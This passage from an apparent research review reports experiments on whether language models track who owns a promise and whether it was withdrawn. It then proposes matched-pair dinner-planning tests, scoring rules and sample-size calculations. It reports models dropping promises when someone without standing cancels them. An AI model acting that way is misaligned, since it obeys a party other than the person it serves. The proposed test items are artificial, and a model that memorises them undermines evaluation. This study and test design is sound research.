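To find out what the models lacked, Wei and colleagues gave them more and more of the correct record. They first gave the models the rule that a promise belongs to the person who received it. In another version, they instead showed the promise and its creditor after every message. Finally, they added a status line, which changed from "open" to "released by Alice" when Alice cancelled. In the table, the columns for the first four models show how often they acted after the creditor or an authorised colleague had released them. The last two columns show how often a model dropped a promise, without asking, because someone without standing had cancelled it.

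| Information supplied | Qwen3.5-9B acted | Gemma acted | GPT-6 Luna acted | Llama acted | Qwen3.8-27B dropped | GPT-6.1 Sol dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 53% | 21% | 32% | 64% | 28% |
| The rule | 72% | 46% | 33% | 31% | 37% | 7% |
| The promise and its creditor | 63% | 74% | 37% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| The same, with the status | 24% | 32% | 3% | 58% | 10% | 0% |

The rule and the creditor's name mostly stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person. Only the status substantially reduced the number of released promises that Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma and GPT-6 Luna carried out. This supports the derivation from the dinner example, since the identity of an entry's owner doesn't indicate whether the entry is still in force.

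Wei and colleagues also conclude that information about ownership can make models perform worse, because Gemma, Llama and GPT-6 Luna acted on more released promises when the record included the creditor's name. But that version of the record began with the words "Open commitment", even after Alice had cancelled. This false status could explain the increase on its own. Testing a version that named the creditor without calling the promise open would show whether the name itself has an effect.

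Nobody supplies a real assistant with a correct record, so the researchers let five of the models keep their own. Each model could add promises to a ledger and mark them as open, released, done or on hold. It saw the ledger after every new message. The instructions didn't specify who may release a promise, except in runs that also included the company's policy.

| Model | Acted on a released promise, without and with the ledger (no policy) | Wrongly recorded a release, ledger alone | Wrongly recorded a release, ledger and policy | Fully correct, policy alone | Fully correct, ledger and policy |
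|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 67% | 46% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 4% | 84% | 14% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 24% | 85% | 68% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 0% | 42% | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 77% | 1% | 63% | 73% |

With the ledger, four of the five models almost never acted on a released promise. But without the policy, when someone without the authority to cancel a promise tried to cancel it, all five often recorded a release and then followed the false entry. Gemma's rate of wrongly dropping promises, after subtracting those it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 55%.

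Adding the policy corrected most of these entries for GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma. All five models then gave fully correct responses more often than with the policy alone, but only GPT-6 Luna's improvement clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty.

Letting a model reason before it answers had a similar effect to giving it a ledger without a policy. With reasoning, the share of released promises that Gemma acted on fell from 53% to 9%, but its adjusted rate of wrongly dropping promises rose from 11% to 46%. Reasoning seems to help a model remember that someone cancelled a promise, but not judge whether that person had the right to cancel it.

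### Why recording a withdrawal can help or hurt

A status line that recorded a release helped several models in the company chat, but a similar addition increased relapse in *StateWise*. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B relapsed 14.8% of the time when it received a correct list of active constraints before every user message. The rate rose to 38.0% when the list also included the withdrawn constraints, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them.

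| What the record or reminder added | Compared with | Model | Acted on something withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn constraints under "do not follow" | A list of active constraints only | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% → 38.0% |
| "Released by Alice" | A record that still called the promise open | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% → 24% |
| "Released by Alice" | A record that still called the promise open | Llama-3.1-8B | 47% → 58% |
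| A sentence saying that the user had revoked the requirement | No reminder | Qwen3-8B | 13.5% → 8.7% |

The two comparisons differ, which explains part of the contradiction. In the company chat, the status line replaced a false entry with a true one. In *StateWise*, the shorter list was already correct, so naming the withdrawn constraints did not correct any error.

The choice of model may explain more. Llama-3.1-8B got worse in *StateWise*, and it was the only model that the status line didn't help in the company chat, where its increase from 47% to 58% could easily be chance. It also benefited least from keeping its own ledger. Perhaps this model tends to act on whatever a record mentions, regardless of status. This is a conjecture, because *StateWise* reports results with the longer list only for this model.

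*StateWise* explains the harm by priming: any prominent mention of a rule, even a negated one, makes the model more likely to follow it. Other experiments show that something like this can happen. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that models told not to mention something became more likely to mention it as the distracting text got longer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for one-word answers while forbidding the expected word. The instruction made that word more probable in 27% of the cases where the model then used it, and in 13% of the cases where it didn't. Most failures occurred because the instruction didn't lower the word's probability enough, rather than because of priming.

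Priming may matter more for withdrawn constraints than we would expect from Rana's overall figures. Forbidding a word raised its probability most often when the word was initially unlikely, and *StateWise* counts relapse only for initially unlikely behaviour. But forbidding a word isn't the same as withdrawing a rule, so this is again only a conjecture.

Two results show that naming a withdrawn rule isn't always harmful. Zhu's reminder named the cancelled function and still reduced relapse. *StateWise* trained Llama to write a record, and the model relapsed about as often when the record left out the withdrawn constraints (27.6%) as when it included them (25.4%). A record that a model has learned to write may therefore affect it differently from a list it is given.

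The layout of the list could also matter. "Released by Alice" appears next to the promise it cancels, whereas the heading "do not follow" appears above a list of rules that look like instructions. A model that gives too little weight to the heading would follow the whole list. The actions also differ, because booking a room requires a separate tool call, while a model can easily add an old closing phrase to a reply it is already writing. Nobody has tested either explanation. An experiment could test the effect of layout by giving the same model the same withdrawn constraints, marked either by a heading or entry by entry.

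*StateWise* added a list of active constraints to the full transcript, so withdrawn constraints were left off the list but remained in the transcript. Relapse was no lower than without a list (14.8% with it, 13.0% without). ReBIND replaced the transcript, and relapse disappeared. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the results suggest that small models relapse partly because the original instruction is still in their input. Deleting it works only if another program has already detected that the user withdrew it.

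## How to build a test of models from these theories

A language model can behave as if it kept a conversational record without keeping one. Suppose an assistant stops giving the total cost after each menu once the user has released it from that promise. It may have registered the release, or it may simply have forgotten the promise. Three simpler explanations compete with the record:

- The model forgets. The further back a line is in the transcript, the less it affects the reply.
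- The last word wins. Whoever spoke last about something decides it.
- The model reacts to wording. The word "nuts" has the same effect whoever said it and whatever has happened since.

We can't rule these out by measuring a model's accuracy on single conversations. For example, a model that forgets its own offers never orders anything without asking, so it appears careful whenever the user has ignored an offer.

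A matched pair is more informative: two conversations of equal length and nearly identical wording that differ in one respect, such as whether the user accepted something, what it covers, whether it is still in force or who said it. The two records differ, so the replies should too. A model that has not retained the line where the conversations differ will reply to both in the same way.

Wei and colleagues built their company chats on this principle. The promise was worded identically in versions of an episode that differed only in who cancelled the request or how. In versions without a cancellation, they put unrelated chatter in its place so that the notice that it was time to act came at the same point. They also worked out in advance what "last speaker wins" and "higher rank wins" would predict for each of 15 kinds of episode. Each of these two rules gets at least one kind wrong that the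 creditor rule gets right.

### Seven pairs for the dinner

The proposed pairs below extend this method to every part of the record. Nobody has run them as a set. A slash separates version A from version B.

| Part of the record | Shared beginning | Where the versions differ | What the user says later | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open possibilities | The user says, "Either Ana or Ben is bringing the wine." | "It isn't Ana." / "It isn't Ben." | "Remind whoever is bringing the wine." | Writes to Ben / writes to Ana |
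| Discourse referents | The assistant asks, "Do you have a tablecloth?" | "Yes." / "No." | "How hot should I iron it?" | Suggests a temperature / asks what "it" is |
| Speaker commitments | One of them says, "The soup is vegetarian", and the other answers, "I see." | The assistant says it / the user says it | "Here's the recipe" (which lists chicken stock) | Takes back its claim / points out the user's mistake |
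| Acceptance | The assistant offers to order the ingredients whenever a menu is ready | "Yes, please always do that." / "Does fish suit red wine?" | "The menu is ready." | Orders / asks first |
| Constraints | The user is planning a dinner and a lunch | "No nuts at the dinner." / "No nuts at the lunch." | "Write a baklava recipe for the dinner." | Without nuts / with nuts |
| Promises | One of them says, "I'll add up the cost after every menu", and the other answers, "Thanks." | The assistant says it / the user says it | "Write another menu." | Gives the total / leaves it to the user |
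| Withdrawal | The user sets limits of 100 euros and one hour | "Forget the price limit." / "Forget the time limit." | "Book the lobster menu if it fits. It costs 140 euros and takes 50 minutes." | Books it / doesn't book it |

Baklava normally contains nuts, so a nut-free recipe is good evidence that the ban had an effect. In version B, leaving out the nuts breaks no rule, but it suggests that the model has applied the lunch's ban to the dinner. A participant who replies "I see" acknowledges the claim about the soup without endorsing it, so only the participant who made the claim has anything to take back.

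The next table shows what a model would do if one of the simpler explanations fully accounted for its behavior. Except where noted, the model would do the same in both versions.

| Part of the record | The model forgets | The last word wins | The model reacts to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open possibilities | Asks who is bringing the wine | Right in both | Writes to the person named last, who is the wrong one each time |
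| Discourse referents | Asks what "it" is | Suggests a temperature, because the user's last message assumes a tablecloth | Suggests a temperature, because "a tablecloth" appears |
| Speaker commitments | Mentions the stock but corrects nobody | Accepts the recipe but corrects nobody | Apologises |
| Acceptance | Asks first | Orders, because nobody has objected since the offer | Orders, because the offer's words appear |
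| Constraints | Includes nuts | Includes nuts, because baklava is the latest request | Leaves out nuts |
| Promises | Leaves out the total | Leaves out the total, because the latest request doesn't mention it | Gives the total |
| Withdrawal | Books the menu | Right in both | Doesn't book, because "100 euros" appears |

Forgetting and wording get none of the seven pairs right. The last-word rule gets two right, because the same user makes every statement about the wine and the limits. It would fail on a third version of the lobster conversation, in which a guest in the same chat says "Forget the price limit." The limit belongs to the user, so it still holds and the assistant shouldn't book.

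The effect of distance needs a separate check. An experimenter can run each pair with one unrelated message before the final request and again with twenty, as Wei and colleagues did. The record is the same at both distances. If the model is forgetting, its replies to the two versions in each pair should become more alike as the distance grows.

Some of these cells already have data. Chen and colleagues cover acceptance and scope most closely, with histories that differ only in how the user answered a proposal. Wei and colleagues cover cancellations by different people. *StateWise* and Zhu's tests with cancelled functions cover withdrawn constraints. The sentence pairs from Zhu and colleagues cover referents, but only within one speaker's text. The number-guessing games come close to covering open possibilities, but they aren't matched pairs. The test in which Robin reads a worksheet aloud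 covers speaker commitments, but it concerns somebody else's assertion, not the model's own. None of the experiments on promises described earlier attributes the same promise to different speakers.

### Scoring a pair

A pair should count as right only if both replies are right, which is how Chen and colleagues scored their pairs. A model that always orders the ingredients gets half of the individual conversations right but none of the pairs.

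Counting reversed pairs, in which the model orders after the ignored offer and asks after the accepted one, also helps. If the user's answer doesn't affect what the model does, right and reversed pairs should be equally common on average. A model with 24% of each therefore probably doesn't respond to the acceptance, while one with 15% right and 2% reversed probably does, even though a model that placed orders at random could get as many as 25% of pairs right.

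Models make some errors even when nobody tries to cancel the promise. Suppose a model leaves out the promised total in 30% of menus in that condition, and in 45% when a guest tries to cancel the promise. Wei and colleagues subtract the first rate from the second, which here attributes 15 percentage points to the guest's message. Subtraction can understate the effect when the baseline is high, because the message can't cause omissions that would have happened anyway. In this example, the message led the model to drop about a fifth of the 70% of promises it would otherwise have kept. A report should therefore give both raw rates.

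A model can also satisfy a rule by accident. *StateWise* doesn't count a rule towards relapse if more than 10% of replies satisfy it when nobody has set it. For the baklava pair, an experimenter would first request recipes without mentioning nuts. If more than 10% of them were nut-free, another dish would be better.

The whole procedure needs a check on a case where there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. The equivalent here would be to compare two runs of version A. If the analysis still shows a difference, it is faulty.

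### Wording, memory and judges

In the acceptance pair, a model could pass just by reacting to the word "yes". A stricter pair uses the same words in both versions. The assistant offers to order the ingredients and to choose the wine, and the user answers either "Yes to the ingredients, no to the wine" or "Yes to the wine, no to the ingredients". This pair tests rejection instead of silence, so the original pair is still needed.

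Each pair should also appear in several wordings. Chen and colleagues had a model reword the users' replies, and kept a new version only if three separate classifications agreed that it still accepted, limited or ignored the proposal as the original had. *StateWise* used an additional test set with new phrasings and tasks. It also helps to add a phrase that shouldn't matter, as Zhu and colleagues did with "in fact".

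Rewording can't fully protect a test from memorisation, because a model may have learned famous examples like the farmer and the donkey from textbooks, and a published test may also enter the training data. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of dialogue games in which one program generates new instances and another, the Game Master, relays messages between the players and enforces the rules. This format would also let the model write its own promise about the total cost, which matters because the model may react differently to its own words than to a promise the experimenter scripted.

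Ordinary code can check whether the assistant placed an order or booked a menu. Code has more trouble recognising that an assistant has taken back a claim, so researchers often use a second language model to judge this. Wei and colleagues compared their judge with a person on 200 messages, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.94 on whether the assistant had asked if a promise still stood, but only 0.64 on whether it had reported dropping a promise and given the cause, because the judge was too lenient. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, agreed with the judge on nearly every label and so shared its errors. Agreement between two models is therefore a poor substitute for checking against people.

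### Restating, judging and acting

Each pair needs three tests, in separate copies of the conversation so that one answer can't act as a reminder for the next. For the withdrawn limit, they could be:

- Restating: "Which of my limits still apply?"
- Judging: "My sister suggests a menu for 140 euros that takes 50 minutes. Does it meet my terms?"
- Acting: "Book the lobster menu if it fits."

A model that copies both limits from the transcript fails the restating test. A model has the information but doesn't act on it if it restates the terms correctly in both versions and still books the menu in both.

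A model that fails to draw an inference can appear to be missing an entry, as in the marzipan example, so the experimenter should also ask it whether walnuts are nuts and whether 140 is more than 100.

The same pairs can show whether a model is better at restating or at acting. To compare two ways of measuring a model's grammar, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) counts the items that the model gets right under only one of them. An experimenter could likewise count the pairs that a model gets right when restating but not when acting, and the reverse.

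### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose we want to detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often a model orders the ingredients after acceptance and after an ignored offer. The informative pairs are the discordant ones, in which the model orders in one version but not the other. With d for the share of discordant pairs and δ for the difference, the number of pairs needed is:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × d / δ² ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

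The 1.960 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) uses the same relation to find the smallest difference a given sample can detect.

If 30% of pairs are discordant, n = 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 236. A ten-point difference then means about 47 right pairs and 24 reversed ones. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, divides the squared difference between these counts by their sum. This gives (47 − 24)² / (47 + 24) ≈ 7.5, which is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Some versions of the test subtract a correction first, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that this reduces power considerably.

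| Share of discordant pairs | Pairs needed to detect a ten-point difference | Pairs needed to show that any difference is under ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 157 | 172 |
| 30% | 236 | 257 |
| 50% | 393 | 429 |

The last column is for predictions that a model should behave the same way in two conversations. For example, an ignored offer should have the same effect as no offer, and a withdrawn limit the same effect as one never set. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to confirm such a prediction, because a small test rarely finds one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) instead uses an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the 90% confidence interval lies within a margin chosen beforehand. The column's figures assume that the true difference is zero. If it is five points, the test needs far more pairs.

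Small tests can mislead. Lin repeatedly drew 200 questions at random from a set of 900 to compare two ways of choosing video frames. In 35.8% of the draws, the difference between the two had the opposite sign from the small difference in the full set. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, calculates that if 30% of 50 pairs are discordant, only 15 pairs are informative. Detecting even a three-to-one split takes about 30 informative pairs.

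Several wordings of the same dinner scenario aren't independent evidence, since a model that mishandles one will often mishandle the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups made the estimated uncertainty on one reading test a third of what it should have been. If each scenario appears in four wordings whose results correlate at 0.5, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, from 236 to 590. That takes 148 different scenarios.

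Running each conversation several times also helps detect smaller differences, because a model may answer differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, detecting a ten-point difference would take 349 pairs with one answer each, or 114 with ten.

Testing all seven parts also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each independent test has a 5% risk, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Dividing the 5% equally among the seven tests raises the number of pairs needed for each part from 236 to about 375. With two versions of each pair and three tasks, all seven parts together require 15,750 conversations, before any rewording or repetition.

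A ten-point difference is a weak standard. It would show only that acceptance has some influence on the model, whereas under the theories an ideal speaker gets every pair right.

### What a failed prediction counts against

If a model orders the ingredients in both versions of the acceptance pair, the fault could lie in the model, in the theory's account of how people talk, or in the assumption linking the theory to the model's behaviour. Running the same pairs with people helps to separate these possibilities.

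If people order after acceptance and ask after silence, but the model always orders, the result counts against the model. If people order in both cases, the result counts against the rule that an offer needs an answer, at least for groceries. Stalnaker's looser formulation, under which silence is enough, would then fit better than an account in which the offer stays on the Table until it is answered. If the model follows the theory and people don't, as happened with "He also feeds it", the result counts against the theory as an account of people, but the model still meets the theory's standard.

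Human performance also shows what score is realistic. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the expected action in 88% of cases. If their errors in the two versions were independent, a model that matched them would get both versions right in about 77% of pairs (0.88²). Schlangen and colleagues report that people averaged 72 out of 100 on Wordle and 80.5 on Taboo, two word games with clear rules, and 100 on a game of identifying what a partner describes. A model that scores 75% on the dinner pairs could therefore be doing badly or as well as people do.

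In the human test, different people should see each version, as in Chen and colleagues' study, because someone who sees both will notice what has changed. The human score is then a difference between two groups, and only the model's score can be a count of pairs. People also make careless mistakes, which don't necessarily refute a theory of conversational norms. If participants order the ingredients after an ignored offer but agree, when asked, that they had no permission, they have broken the rule without refuting it. Participants should therefore judge replies as well as write them.

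The linking assumption is the easiest to overlook. The acceptance pair assumes that an assistant with permission to order will do so. But a company may have trained its assistant to confirm every purchase. Such an assistant will ask before ordering in both versions, however well it tracks what the user accepted. This explanation is more likely if the assistant can correctly restate which arrangements the user accepted. An experimenter could check it by replacing the grocery order with a free action that is easy to undo, such as adding each finished menu to a shared folder.
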